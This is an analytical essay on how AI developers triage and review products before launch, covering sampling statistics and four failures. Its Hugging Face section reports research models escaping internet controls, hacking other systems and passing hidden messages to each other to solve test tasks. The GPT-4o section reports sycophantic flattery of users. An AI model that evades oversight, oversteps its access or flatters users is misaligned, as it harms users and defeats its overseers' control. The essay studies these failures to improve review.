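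A company could keep the executive's authority and make it harder to misuse. An objection from the safety group could hold a release by default, and the chief executive could lift the hold only by sending the board a signed, written explanation before the launch. OpenAI already has parts of this. It documents the group's decisions and reasoning, lets employees ask for a summary of test results and recommendations, and commits to publishing its reasons for major releases. It can redact these or leave out highly sensitive material. Its framework does not require leadership to tell the public when it rejects the group's advice.

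The group also needs people to produce the evidence it reads. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the company did move those specialists elsewhere, they may still do the same tests. But an advisory group that receives less detailed reports will find fewer reasons to object, and a veto would not help it notice what the reports left out.

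## How accurately triage finds the risky products

Reviewers can use their power only on the products that triage sends them. Neither Microsoft nor Meta appears to have published how often its triage puts a risky product in a low tier, though Microsoft counts its reviews and Meta has said what share of its assessments it planned to automate. The other large developers seem unlikely to publish this figure, since they don't appear to report even how many products they refuse.

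### A worked example

Suppose a company receives 2,500 submissions in a year, of which 100 are truly risky. Triage flags 450 products for specialist review, including 80 of the 100 risky ones. The totals of 2,500 and 450 resemble Microsoft's yearly counts of generative AI reviews and Sensitive Use cases, though Microsoft doesn't say that the Sensitive Use cases are part of the generative AI reviews. The other numbers are assumptions.

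| | Truly risky | Not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 370 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 2,030 | 2,050 |
| Total | 100 | 2,400 | 2,500 |

Triage here flags 80 of the 100 risky products, a sensitivity of 80%, and misses the other 20. It also flags 370 harmless products, which are false alarms. Only 18% of the flagged products are risky, so specialists would find nothing seriously wrong with more than four in five of them. The triage rule is still useful, though specialists might conclude otherwise, because 450 products chosen at random would include only about 18 of the risky ones.

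The 20 misses are about 1% of the 2,050 unflagged products. A manager could therefore truthfully say that 99% of the products triage clears are safe, even though triage missed a fifth of the dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. Triage sorts 84% of the products correctly, but a rule that flagged nothing would sort 96% correctly, because nearly every product is harmless.

Sensitivity can mislead too if a company reports it alone, since flagging every product would raise it to 100%. Readers also need to know how many products triage flagged.

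### Why a company can't see its misses

The company in the example would know only the total of the table's second row, but it would know all of the first row because specialists review all 450 flagged products. Suppose 200 of the submissions were risky and triage caught the same 80. The specialists' files would look the same, with 450 cases and 80 risky products, but the sensitivity would be 40%, and 120 risky products would have launched without specialist review.

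Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive, so they rarely find out which of the other patients were ill.

Low-tier products get some testing, usually by the product team, but that testing may not reveal that a product belongs in a higher tier. The refund agent passed the standard tier's fixed prompts, none of which tested whether a customer could talk it into paying.

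The first row is also less certain than it looks. If the red team fails to break a dangerous product, the company will record a false alarm. Reviewers who want to reduce their workload may then relax the rule that flagged it, and similar products will stop reaching them. False alarms are the only triage errors a company can find among flagged cases, so a company that learns only from those cases will rarely find a reason to flag more products and is likely to flag fewer over time.

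### Testing products that triage cleared

The remedy is to pick some low-tier products at random and test them as if triage had flagged them. If a fraction m of the low tier is risky, the chance that n randomly chosen products all turn out clean is about

(1 − m)ⁿ

If 1% of low-tier products were risky, the chance of finding no serious failure in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So a company that tests 300 and finds no serious failure can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its low-tier products are risky. As a rule of thumb, when no product fails, the upper limit on the risky share is 3 divided by the number of products tested.

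In the example, even one per cent is about 20 products. A clean sample of 300 would therefore show only that triage had caught at least about 80% of the risky products. With a clean sample of 60, triage could have missed about 100 risky products, and its sensitivity could be as low as 44%.

With 20 misses in the low tier, a random sample of 300 products would probably include some of them, about three on average. If the testers found exactly three, the company's best estimate of the miss rate would be 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. That means between four and 59 misses in the whole tier, or a sensitivity between 58% and 95%. The range is wide, but the company could also examine the three products' intake forms to see which question had failed to flag each one.

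A large company needs a sample only slightly larger than a small company's, but more misses could go undetected. If Meta automated 45,000 decisions a year, a sample of 300 with no misses would still be consistent with up to about 450 misses that year.

The main obstacle is the amount of work involved. At the pace of Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2025, 300 operations on products that are probably harmless would take nearly three years. A lighter test would take less work, but a clean result would be weaker evidence. If testers found a serious failure in only half of the products that had one, 300 clean results would put the upper limit on the share of products with a serious failure at 2%, and the company would need about 600 to lower it to 1%.

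A second review would take even less work. An experienced reviewer could examine 300 random products without seeing their tiers, check permissions and code directly, and send the red team only those that should have been flagged. At half a day each, this would take 150 working days of one person's time. It should catch false or outdated answers on the form, but not dangers that the second reviewer also fails to think of, so the company would still have to attack a few of the products that both reviews had cleared.

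The company could also sample more heavily from products that can spend money or read private records, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall rate. It still has to choose products randomly within each group. If managers volunteer products for the audit, or teams have time to prepare, the sample will look safer than the tier it came from.

The audits of automated decisions that Meta mentioned to Allyn and Bond come closest to this, because they cover projects that no person assessed. But Meta didn't explain whether its auditors test the products or only reread the questionnaires and confirm that the software followed its rules. Auditors who only reread the questionnaire would approve the refund agent's low tier, because the software had applied the rule correctly to a misleading answer.

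Microsoft doesn't mention random tests of low-tier products as part of its new quality control, so neither company has described an audit that would let it calculate how many risky products its triage misses.

### How well people and software apply a risk rule

Researchers have measured how well people and language models classify AI systems, mostly under the EU's AI Act, whose categories are public. "High-risk" in that law is a legal category, and a system can belong to it even if it withstands every attack. These studies can therefore show how well people and models apply a rule, but not whether the rule identifies the products that a red team would break.

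In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, classified 106 systems from a public library under drafts of the EU law. The systems came from ten business functions, and each entry described the problem, the system and how people would use it. The staff rated 19 systems high-risk and 44 low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. They couldn't place the other 42, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been from 18% to 58%.

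Systems for some business functions were easy to classify. Nine of the ten for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. One difficulty was whether a bank that is legally required to look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" law enforcement. Another, in employment, was whether an AI that suggests routes to a truck driver is allocating tasks, which appliedAI thought might depend on whether the employer punishes drivers who ignore its suggestions.

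The 40% that staff couldn't place is probably higher than the share a company's own triage would leave unclear. Reviewers inside a company can ask the product team for missing details, and appliedAI concedes that more information might have settled some of its cases. The law was also still a draft. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the European Commission published its draft guidance only on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. But some cases will still be doubtful, and routing software with no "unclear" option will assign them to a tier without flagging the doubt.

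*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, an appliedAI Institute for Europe study of 628 German startups, comes closest to measuring an error rate. Software searched the web for each startup's products and produced 2,451 descriptions of how people use them. Five language models classified each use, and the most common label was kept. Two experienced reviewers then checked the labels and changed those they thought wrong. The institute compared the models' labels with the reviewers' final ones, counting only each startup's riskiest use.

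The reviewers couldn't classify 69 startups. They judged 142 of the other 559 to be high-risk, and the models had flagged all of them. The models had also flagged 55 startups that the reviewers put in a lower risk class. Taken at face value, these figures give a sensitivity of 100%, with false alarms for 13% of the startups that were not high-risk.

The perfect score is weak evidence, because the reviewers started from the models' answers. A reviewer who reads "low-risk" above a detailed and plausible justification may well accept the label even when it is wrong, and the error then counts as a correct answer. The appliedAI Institute for Europe says it decided against stronger methods because it wanted an exploratory map of the startups, not regulatory certainty. Its staff also refined their instructions to the models when the models misclassified certain kinds of use, so the models may do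 worse on products that were not used to tune them.

Leaving out the 69 startups that were hardest to classify also helped the score. If 20 of them were really high-risk and a company's triage had put them in a low tier, the sensitivity would fall from 100% to 88%. For several of the 69, the classification depended on a single detail. For example, the institute couldn't classify one company's motion-tracking system because its description didn't make clear whether the system could identify the people it tracked.

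The false alarms are better evidence, since the reviewers had to disagree with the models to record one. A company still can't assume that its flagged products would be risky as often as the flagged startups were. About 72% of the startups that the models flagged were high-risk, but 25% of all the startups were high-risk to begin with. In the worked example, only 4% of products are risky. With the same error rates, triage would flag about 417 of the 2,500 products, and only 24% of those would be risky.

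When the models' votes tied, the software assigned the lower risk class, which would be dangerous in a company's triage. Triage software should assign the higher class or refer the case to a person, because a tie is a good sign that the case is difficult.

### People who classify their own products

At most companies, someone who helped build a product is the first to classify it. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff as they used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the AI Act. The researchers watched 11 of them classify their own projects, while the other 67 worked alone.

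Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment of their system. Answering it properly required knowing the scope of about 20 laws. Participants in the observed sessions could ask staff to explain a question, but only half of those who answered a later survey felt confident using the tool by themselves.

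The 46 who didn't report difficulty may still have misunderstood some questions, since people who misread a question usually think they have understood it. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could use it and misclassify a system without noticing. Participants valued having an expert to contact more than any other kind of help, but only 9% of the 67 clicked to see the contact details.

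Several people in the observed group also made mistakes when asked whether their system was intended for a prohibited practice, because they considered how somebody might misuse it. The question concerned only intended use. Microsoft's Sensitive Use triggers do cover foreseeable misuse, so an employee who has to satisfy both sets of rules must consider misuse on one form and ignore it on the other. Asking about intended use and misuse in separate questions would be safer than relying on people to remember the difference.

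This study is the closest to real intake because employees answered questions about their own company's systems, but Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure how many classifications were correct. Many of the difficulties also came from legal terms, which a company can avoid by asking for plain facts, as Microsoft says it now does.

### Whether reviewers agree with each other

Measuring an error rate also requires knowing which tier each product belongs in. If two competent reviewers would put the same product in different tiers, the number of misses the company counts depends partly on which of them checks its work.

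For *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into three classes. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements where they had to judge whether a risk was specific to AI.

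Suppose two reviewers each flag 450 of the 2,500 products. They would agree on about 70% of the products by chance, because both leave most of them unflagged. A kappa of 0.69 would raise agreement to 91%, but they would still disagree about roughly 230 products, and a quarter of each reviewer's flagged list would be missing from the other's. The raters were sorting legal requirements, not products, so agreement between product reviewers might be higher or lower.

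Agreement between people and language models can look higher. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), experts agreed with a model's risk class for 90% of 138 uses of AI. For the other 14, the experts thought there was too little information to decide, but the model had answered "low risk". If a company let such a model read its intake forms, the vaguest forms could get the lightest review, as can happen with Canada's questionnaire. Software that returned incomplete forms to the product team would avoid this problem but add some delay.

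People seem to find it harder to agree on what could go wrong than on a broad risk class. In the same study, groups of three annotators judged whether the risks listed for each use were correct. They accepted 93% of the risks overall, but their agreement was 25% on a standard measure. This low figure may overstate how much they disagreed, because a few disagreements can lower such a measure sharply when nearly every answer is yes.

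*LITMUS* (2026) had similar results. People checked "risk cards", which describe the possible harms of particular AI uses, and their agreement was satisfactory but imperfect. Agreement between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o on whether the material was relevant was lower, at 0.552. That comparison used only 50 items, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence about the software a company would use today. It still suggests caution about measuring triage against a single reviewer, human or machine.

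*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) avoids disagreement by generating scenarios whose risk level follows from the law. A language model with access to reference documents scored 0.82, 0.88 and 0.85 on the high-risk class. If these are precision, sensitivity and their combined score, in the usual order, the system missed about one high-risk scenario in eight. The researchers present this as a demonstration of their data, not an evaluation of the system. Real products would probably be harder to classify, because product teams won't describe their work in the law's terms.

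Research ethics boards at different hospitals also sometimes reach different decisions about the same medical study protocol. The comparison with AI companies is loose, since the boards belong to separate institutions, while a company can train its reviewers together and give them one set of rules. A company could also measure its reviewers' consistency with little effort, by sending the same 50 intake forms to two of them and counting how often they choose different tiers. This wouldn't reveal dangers that both reviewers overlook, but frequent disagreement would show that a product's tier depended partly on who read its form.

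### Why incident counts don't fill the gap

A company that doesn't test its low tier might hope that complaints will reveal the risky products that triage missed. About 5% of the 11,000 submissions to Microsoft's security response centre in 2025 became full AI cases. Microsoft doesn't say whether all 11,000 concerned AI, so the 5% can't be taken as the share of AI reports that turned out to be serious.

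Many of the cases were not confirmed faults either. In Microsoft's breakdown, 28% were "not a vulnerability", 7.4% were "not a safety harm", and staff couldn't reproduce another 4.5%. If the breakdown covers the 600 or so full cases, that leaves about 360. The largest groups left are information leaks, at 21.3% of all cases, and harm from the AI itself, at 13%. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and the percentages are a rough guide.

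Even 360 confirmed faults would be weak evidence of how accurate triage is, because Microsoft counts cases rather than products and doesn't give the products' tiers. The faults could come from 300 products or 30. Some could be in products that triage had correctly flagged and the red team had tested, since testing doesn't remove every fault.

The number of reports also depends on how many people look for problems. A popular assistant attracts thousands of researchers, while a tool that Microsoft builds for one hospital may attract none. Microsoft saw more attacks hidden in audio, images and QR codes in 2025, and attributes the increase partly to researchers' experiments. Some harms may never be reported. For example, a job applicant whom a biased system ranks last will probably assume that someone else was better.

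A company could improve on raw counts by matching each confirmed incident to the product's original tier. Microsoft is developing internal tools that show risk assessments, adversarial tests and incident data together, so it may soon be able to do this. But the result would still not measure triage's sensitivity. In the worked example, suppose fixes from the specialists' work prevent incidents in 60 of the 80 risky products that triage flagged, and the other 20 each have an incident after launch. If ten of the 20 that triage missed also have one, the records will show 30 risky products, of which triage had flagged 20, so its sensitivity will appear to be 67% instead of 80%.

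If outsiders pay less attention to the low tier and only two of the misses become known, the apparent sensitivity rises to 91%. The true figure is 80% in both cases, so the company would look better only because fewer people had examined its products. If a low-tier product fails badly, the incident shows that triage missed it, and the company can go back to the intake form to find out why.

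## What reviews have missed

Outsiders can seldom trace a failure back to an intake form or a tier, because only the company has those records. Four failures are documented well enough to show roughly where the process went wrong. Microsoft tested a new model on the public without the approval it was supposed to get. OpenAI reviewed an update to ChatGPT but had no test for the update's main fault. Meta's reviewers approved rules that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. The last failure involved an OpenAI research model that no product review covered, because the company never planned to release it.

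### Bing in India: the board that never got the file

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, dates the board's processes to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared a file for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with results from adversarial testing where appropriate. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product.

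Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said in a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval, and that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users. By this account, the board then did nothing to stop a wider release.

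At least one user in India complained publicly that a Microsoft chatbot had called them "irrelevant and doomed", in a post on Microsoft's support forum dated 23 November 2022 (Fortune, 2023). Nobody has shown that this chatbot was the GPT-4 version or that the board saw the complaint. But its tone resembled that of the new Bing, which in February 2023, while open to a limited group, called itself Sydney and told the journalist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him.

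Microsoft's account of the Indian tests has changed. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* included Microsoft's explanation at the time that it had tested a chat feature in India with earlier models. In June 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. Microsoft later confirmed the GPT-4 test it had denied, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test.

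Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand, but Microsoft's confirmation makes it fairly certain that staff skipped the board. The reason is less clear. They may have thought a small test didn't count as a release, or they may have known it did and gone ahead anyway.

A review might not have prevented the trouble. Microsoft says that its experts and OpenAI's red-teamed the model extensively, that testers attacked Bing Chat in numerous rounds before the limited preview, and that others looked for problems in harmless use, but Sydney still appeared. The board might also have approved the Indian test, though a review would at least have made somebody responsible for reading the complaints.

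Microsoft later limited the number of exchanges in a Bing session to stop long conversations from drifting. Neither company appears to have announced a change to the board's procedure in response to the Indian test. The thresholds probably didn't need changing, since Microsoft says the joint process did review GPT-4 at some point. It would have been more useful to add a technical lock that prevented anyone outside the two companies from using a new model until the system had a record of the board's approval.

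### The GPT-4o update: no test for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

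Unlike the Indian test, this update had been through a review, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

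Most of the automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance and the tendency of models to mirror their users, but this work had not become part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI weighed this against the favourable results and launched the model.

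The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured user approval, and the same kind of approval had helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so a test of user preference can give a sycophantic model a high score.

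The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one update in ten makes a model seriously sycophantic, and that users in A/B tests prefer the new version for 90% of those updates and 60% of the others. A good A/B result then raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to 14%. Suppose also that testers say the model feels off for 60% of the sycophantic updates and 15% of the others. If their impressions are independent of the A/B result, a complaint from them raises the chance to 40%. With about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a 40% risk would easily justify a few more days of testing.

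OpenAI could have started with two existing public sets of questions about sycophancy that Georgetown Law points to. These might have missed some of the problem, because a model can avoid agreeing with a false statement and still praise someone for a dangerous decision. A tester playing an unwell or lonely user would also have helped.

It took OpenAI two days of monitoring to conclude that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its launch rules:

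- Problems of behaviour, including deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch.
- OpenAI can block on an indirect measurement or on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates may first go to users who volunteer to test them and send comments.

These rules address the actual mistake but leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, or how strongly, before their doubts outweigh good numbers. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief found no independent way to check that the company had made the changes.

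OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and it didn't announce this update because it expected the changes to be subtle. But a higher risk tier might not have helped, because a red team that looked only for ways to misuse the model could have tested the update for a month without noticing how it responded to users who meant no harm.

### Meta's chatbot rules: approved by the right people

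In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out the chatbot replies that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" replies to a child, though *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that they prohibited describing sexual actions to a child in role play. Global News reported that other passages allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

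*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, Dawn's copy of the Reuters story, reports that the document also listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, as having approved it. A good triage system would send a hard question about children to these same people, so better triage would have changed little.

Meta confirmed that the document was real and, after Reuters sent questions, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such content "never should have been allowed", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*. Meta later restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers on topics including self-harm and romance. Senator Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, noted that the company called the passages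 an error and found it "inexplicable" that they had ever been there. He urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

The rule separated romantic conversation from descriptions of sex, which suggests that somebody had thought about where the limit should be and put it in the wrong place. Senior staff may have signed the very long document after reading only the parts that concerned their own departments, as happens in most large organisations. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* adds that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" under the standards, so whoever wrote them may have thought of these examples as the least that a chatbot had to achieve. This makes the passages easier to understand, but a minimum standard is what decides whether a bad reply gets through.

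Rules like these also determine what counts as a failed test. If a red teamer had posed as an eight-year-old and received a romantic answer, anyone scoring the conversation against Meta's standards would have recorded a pass. Repeating the test would have produced more passes. A red team can correct this kind of mistake only if it is allowed to object to the standard as well as apply it.

The leak doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots spoke to children in this way. Meta withdrew the passages in the same month that a reporter asked about them, apparently without any new test or research. A child-safety specialist with the power to reject individual passages, or an outsider paid to mark whatever would look indefensible in a newspaper, might have had them removed before anyone trained a chatbot on them.

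### Hugging Face: a model that was never a product

The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research model for use inside OpenAI, with no product team or launch date. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and staff were measuring how well it could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the model and others got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, where they obtained limited private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

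Nobody had told the models to attack another company, and they were mostly looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks may have no known solution. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages came from the unsolved 198. Each unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other task. If someone had reviewed the test as a product, they might have asked what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task.

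OpenAI monitored much of its internal work, concentrating on the activities it considered most dangerous, which were the internal use of frontier models and its main training runs. Its monitors did not cover these evaluations. This was in effect a triage decision, and it left a capable hacking model unmonitored. The evaluations also lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, because they were meant to test what the models could do without those safeguards.

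Any company that sorts models by capability faces a circular problem. Under OpenAI's framework, tests determine a model's rating, which determines its safeguards. The most dangerous tests of a new model therefore happen before anyone knows which safeguards it needs. One solution is to assume that a new model is at least as dangerous as the strongest earlier one until the results show otherwise.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May a team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service, and the next day the security team opened an incident. The team closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes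 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first observation and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its monitoring and put stronger barriers around tests that run code written by a model. It paused much of this work and checked each part before letting it restart. For the most serious alerts, the system now pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It plans to extend its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment.

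OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. But the company had improved its monitors using knowledge of this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. In another test after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for products but less useful for evaluations that deliberately leave safeguards out, so those evaluations need monitoring and isolation from other systems.

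### Which failures better triage would have caught

Better triage, in the broad sense of getting risky work to a reviewer, could have helped with Bing and Hugging Face, but GPT-4o and Meta's rules had already reached reviewers.

| Failure | Stage | Earliest known warning | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India | Submission | Users' reports of strange behaviour | No outside use of a model without recorded approval |
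| GPT-4o update | Testing, then the launch decision | Testers' comments before launch | A sycophancy test, and a delay when testers have doubts |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Approval | None made public | Specialist approval of each passage about children |
| Hugging Face | Scope of review | A team's observation in late May | Monitoring of internal tests, with a rule for stopping them |

These categories overlap. In April 2025, OpenAI would have needed a better decision as well as a better test, since its testers had expressed doubts before launch. The Hugging Face incident began outside the scope of review, but it lasted as long as it did because a warning from one team didn't reach the people in charge of another.

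In at least three of the cases, somebody noticed a problem before the company acted on it. A short automatic delay, long enough for a second person to investigate, would have been worth trying in all three. It would hold up releases much less than letting every concern act as a veto. Nobody outside the companies knows how often testers say that a model feels slightly off and turn out to be wrong, so a company that treated every such remark as a veto might release very little.

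### Failures that become public, and catches that don't

These four cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is. They were chosen to illustrate different problems at different stages, and each became public in a different way. A former employee described the Indian test. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, and a leaked document exposed Meta's rules. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were involved.

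A failure may never become public without a famous product, an angry employee or a victim able to detect it. Suppose a company's reviews let through 40 dangerous products because of wrong answers at intake and another 40 because of weak tests. If outsiders learn of one in 20 of the intake failures and one in four of the testing failures, the public record will contain two intake failures and ten testing failures. Readers would think testing was the main problem. Reviewers would have to estimate their miss rate from a random sample of products, because it can't be calculated from public scandals.

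New laws may not fill the gap. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires reports only of certain severe events that happen outside red teaming "or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they broke out, so a company could argue that the bill would not require it to report that incident.

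The dangerous products that reviews stop are even harder to count. Ten public failures could come from a review that stopped 90 of 100 dangerous products, or from one that stopped ten of 20. Companies do publish some of the cases they catch, and the most prominent recent ones concern hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back work on Astra after internal tests. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026).

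Both look like real catches, since internal concern changed what the companies did. Companies also have an unusually strong reason to publish catches like these, because customers who hear that a model is too good at hacking for general release learn that it is very capable. A company gets no such benefit from announcing that its shopping assistant gave refunds to anyone who asked, so catches of that kind mostly stay in internal files. Microsoft has described some smaller catches, such as the image filter it tightened before launch, but it chose which ones to describe.

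One account of a model nearly skipping review by the Deployment Safety Board became public only through a lawsuit. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board, and that she did not believe this was true. She had the model reviewed anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but if it is accurate, the model reached the board because one executive didn't accept another's word that it was exempt.

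## How reviews hold up against launch dates

If Murati's account is right, someone tried to have a model skip its review. Launch pressure can also weaken a review that does happen. A company can give testers fewer days or an earlier version of the product, reward staff mainly for shipping, or cut or reassign its reviewers. It can also waive a requirement, or lower one because a competitor has lowered its own.

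### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. It also reports that one current tester called this "reckless" and that some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* adds that the short deadlines applied to outside testers as well as OpenAI's own safety staff.

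Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the company's Preparedness Framework, which came out four days after the story. In it, OpenAI argues that it now releases models more often because improving them takes less training, so it needs automated tests that can keep up.

Both accounts could be true. Software can run in an afternoon what once took testers a month, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a model got. Some faults do take a long time to find, though. Suppose that testers need w weeks on average to find a particular fault, and are equally likely to find it at any moment. The chance that they find it within t weeks is

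1 − e^(−t/w)

A week of testing has a 99% chance of finding a fault that takes one working day to find on average, but only a 22% chance if the fault takes four weeks. Six months would almost certainly be enough to find the slower one. Automation that made testers ten times faster would raise the 22% to 92%. But it can't speed up a study of whether novices can follow a model's laboratory advice, because the novices have to work at their own pace. A short deadline is most likely to cut work of that kind.

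The testers spoke anonymously about early 2025. OpenAI took longer over Astra's hacking abilities. The Critical designation came 25 days after its first public warning. But Astra was the most worrying model OpenAI had ever tested, so this is weak evidence of how long an ordinary update gets.

### Testing an earlier version

According to Borgmann's short summary, *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models instead of the final ones. This saves time because testers can work while training continues. The Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate what an attacker could get out of the "deployment candidate", which sounds like the version meant for release, though a candidate can still change after testing.

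A late change to a model can matter a great deal, as the GPT-4o update showed. Suppose thorough testing leaves a 2% chance of a serious fault in the early version, and the remaining training introduces a new one 5% of the time. The released model then has about a 7% chance of a serious fault, and more testing of the early version could not bring that below 5%. A company in a hurry would do better to rerun its automated tests on the final version and have its experts repeat the attacks that came closest to working.

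### Rewards for shipping, and fewer reviewers

Most of the evidence about rewards is testimony from former employees. Jan Leike, who was OpenAI's head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leadership over safety, and complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Krieger similarly said that Meta doesn't evaluate product managers chiefly on privacy. Neither account includes details of how a company decides on bonuses or promotions, which would be better evidence.

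In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance quotes a leaked memo in which Protti wrote that moving from manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", so the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas. Meta also appears to have merged three groups, including the data protection officer's office, into one run from London.

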